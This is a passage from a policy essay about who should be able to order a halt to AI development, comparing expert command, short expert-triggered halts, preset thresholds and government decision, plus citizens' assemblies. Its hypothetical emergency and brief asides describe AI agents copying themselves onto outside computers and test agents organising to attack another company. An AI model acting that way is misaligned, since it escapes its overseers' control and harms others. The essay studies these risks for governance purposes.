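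Waiting for better evidence may not be possible either. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt should come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would also have to control every computer that might run it. The decision would therefore always rest on incomplete evidence, which is some reason to give it to the people who understand that evidence best.

### The case against

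Even the scientists who understand the evidence best can't derive the threshold for a halt from it alone, because the threshold also depends on value judgements. Experts can also disagree about what the evidence shows. The UN panel saw all the conditions for losing control of AI in the Hugging Face incident, but Heidy Khlaaf saw a badly designed test. If the panel had been able to order a halt, it would have had to impose one of these interpretations on everyone who held the other.

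Buterin himself warns that central authorities can be dangerous. He blames centralised judgement for the WHO's slowness to accept that COVID-19 was airborne, and compulsory measures for a political backlash that may last decades. The United States rejected the amended health regulations partly over powers that the text didn't contain, and opponents of a panel that could shut down an industry would have a much stronger argument because its powers would be real.

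Enforcement is the hardest objection to answer. Scientists have no police, and the states that could enforce their order are the ones that host the data centres. If the United States and China both ignored the order, it would affect only about a tenth of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers, according to estimates the UN panel quotes. It would then do little to reduce the danger, and it would widen the two countries' lead over every country that obeyed. Buterin's chips would solve this in principle, but both governments would first have to agree to accept them and not to make chips without the lock.

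Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China control. Inspectors would represent the two countries, and each government would trust the result because its own people had checked it. This may be the only arrangement either would sign, but it gives up the independence from national rivalry that made rule by scientists attractive.

### Four designs and one emergency

There are at least two compromises between letting scientists order a halt and letting them only advise one. Experts could start a short halt that lapses unless governments confirm it, or governments could set the conditions for a halt in advance and leave experts to certify that they have been met. A hypothetical emergency shows how all four designs might work.

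Suppose a company's AI agents have copied themselves onto outside computers, and engineers can't tell whether they have found every copy. In ten days the company will begin a much larger training run using the same methods. A scientific panel takes three days to study the case and estimates a 1% to 10% chance that the new run will lead to a catastrophe. Two major powers, which host most of the world's large data centres, think the panel is exaggerating and object to any halt.

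If the *experts command*, the panel can order a halt on the third day. Its members must first decide whether a range of 1–10% is high enough, a value judgement that no government has made for them. The two objecting powers may then refuse. With Buterin's chips they couldn't refuse, but the last weekly approval could have up to seven days left, so the three bodies would have to withhold the next one by the third day to be sure of stopping every chip in time. Withholding approval would also stop AI systems unrelated to the emergency, including any that hospitals relied on.

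If the *experts trigger a short halt*, they can also act on the third day, but for only thirty days. Investigators could use the month to hunt for copies of the agents and narrow the panel's range. The two powers might obey a month's pause they had accepted by treaty, even if they would defy an open-ended one. Whether the halt continues on day 33 depends on the confirmation rule. Under the MIRI draft, it would end if either the United States or China withheld approval. If the treaty instead continued a halt unless most governments voted to end it, the objectors would have to win over other countries or openly break the treaty.

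If governments fix the threshold in advance, objections made during the emergency carry no legal weight. But the decision could then depend on how differing risk estimates are averaged, a technical choice that no minister had discussed. Suppose governments had agreed to halt at a risk of 4%, and the estimates were 1% and 10%. The ordinary average is 5.5%, which would require a halt. The geometric mean (the square root of the two numbers multiplied together), which many forecasters prefer, is about 3.2% and would let the training go ahead.

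Governments could avoid this by choosing conditions that inspectors can observe, such as a training run above 10²⁴ operations or an AI system that copies itself outside its owner's network. Experts could certify within a day or two that such a condition had been met. But somebody has to think of each condition beforehand, and few people drafting a list in 2025 would have included hundreds of test agents organising themselves to attack another company.

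If a panel advises and governments decide, the panel reports on the third day and the governments then negotiate for a week. With two major powers opposed, they would probably not reach a common decision by the tenth day. The company's home government could stop the training run alone within hours, as the US government stopped Fable, but here it may be one of the objectors.

Nobody has tested how the public would react to these designs, so the last two columns below are guesses based on what happened to the WHO.

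| Design | Who decides | How soon | Cost in trust of a false alarm | Cost in trust of a missed alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts command | The panel | Day 3, if states obey | Very high, and almost all of it falls on the panel | Very high for the panel if it chose not to act |
| Experts trigger a short halt | The panel, then governments | Day 3, with a vote by day 33 | Moderate, because the halt is brief, but it grows with repetition | Falls on governments if they ended the halt |
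| Governments fix the threshold | Governments beforehand, then the panel certifies | Day 3 to 5, if the case fits the rule | Shared, and governments can revise the rule | Falls mostly on the rule and its authors |
| Governments decide on advice | Governments | Possibly not within ten days | Falls mainly on governments, partly on their advisers | Falls on governments, though advisers may share it |

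Even an excellent panel would raise many false alarms. If it called for a halt each time the risk reached 5%, and its estimates were perfectly accurate, 19 out of 20 halts would turn out to have been unnecessary. After ten halts, there would still be a 60% chance that none had prevented anything. People who judged the panel by results would conclude that its alarms were always false.

The risk of losing public trust is a strong reason not to let scientists order a halt alone. A panel that loses people's trust by giving orders also loses the ability to warn them of later dangers. Advisers get blamed too, as when critics attacked the WHO for failures in countries that had ignored its advice. But an adviser can at least point to a published warning that a government disregarded.

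The short halt works best in this emergency. It is as fast as giving scientists full command, it commits the world to a month instead of years, and it leaves governments responsible for what follows. It would need safeguards that the MIRI draft lacks. The treaty should prevent a veto during the thirty days, require the panel to publish its evidence within the first week, as far as security allows, and forbid it to start a second halt on the same evidence. Without that last rule, a determined panel could extend the halt indefinitely on its own authority by renewing the order every month.

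Thresholds fixed in advance are better for routine work, where inspectors can measure what is being limited and governments have had time to debate the limit. Governments should decide whether to impose a halt lasting years, because it would redistribute so much wealth and military power that Paul Tucker would leave the decision to elected politicians. None of these arrangements would make two major powers observe a halt they were determined to refuse.

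### Where the public could come in

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to reflect the population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly had 99 ordinary members, who spent five weekends on abortion law in 2016 and 2017. They recommended ending the constitutional ban, and voters agreed in a referendum in 2018. An assembly like that couldn't finish in ten days, so it would have no part in the emergency itself.

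An assembly could be useful beforehand, when governments choose a threshold. Scientists could explain what a 4% risk means and economists what a halt might cost, and the members could then discuss which mistake they would rather risk. They would need to hear from experts who disagreed, or whoever picked the speakers could steer the result. An assembly could also help to judge whether a long ban had the public support that the Statement on Superintelligence requires. People who had heard both sides over several weekends would give a better answer than people answering a single poll question.

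A single world assembly would seem odd to the countries that build AI. If organisers chose 100 people in proportion to population, about four would be American and about 35 would come from China and India. That is fair if everyone shares the risk, but the US government is unlikely to accept a threshold from such a group. Separate national assemblies, working from the same evidence, might be more useful to negotiators. If the American assembly set the threshold at 10% and the Brazilian one at 1%, their governments would know that they disagreed about how much risk to accept, and that another scientific report wouldn't settle the disagreement.
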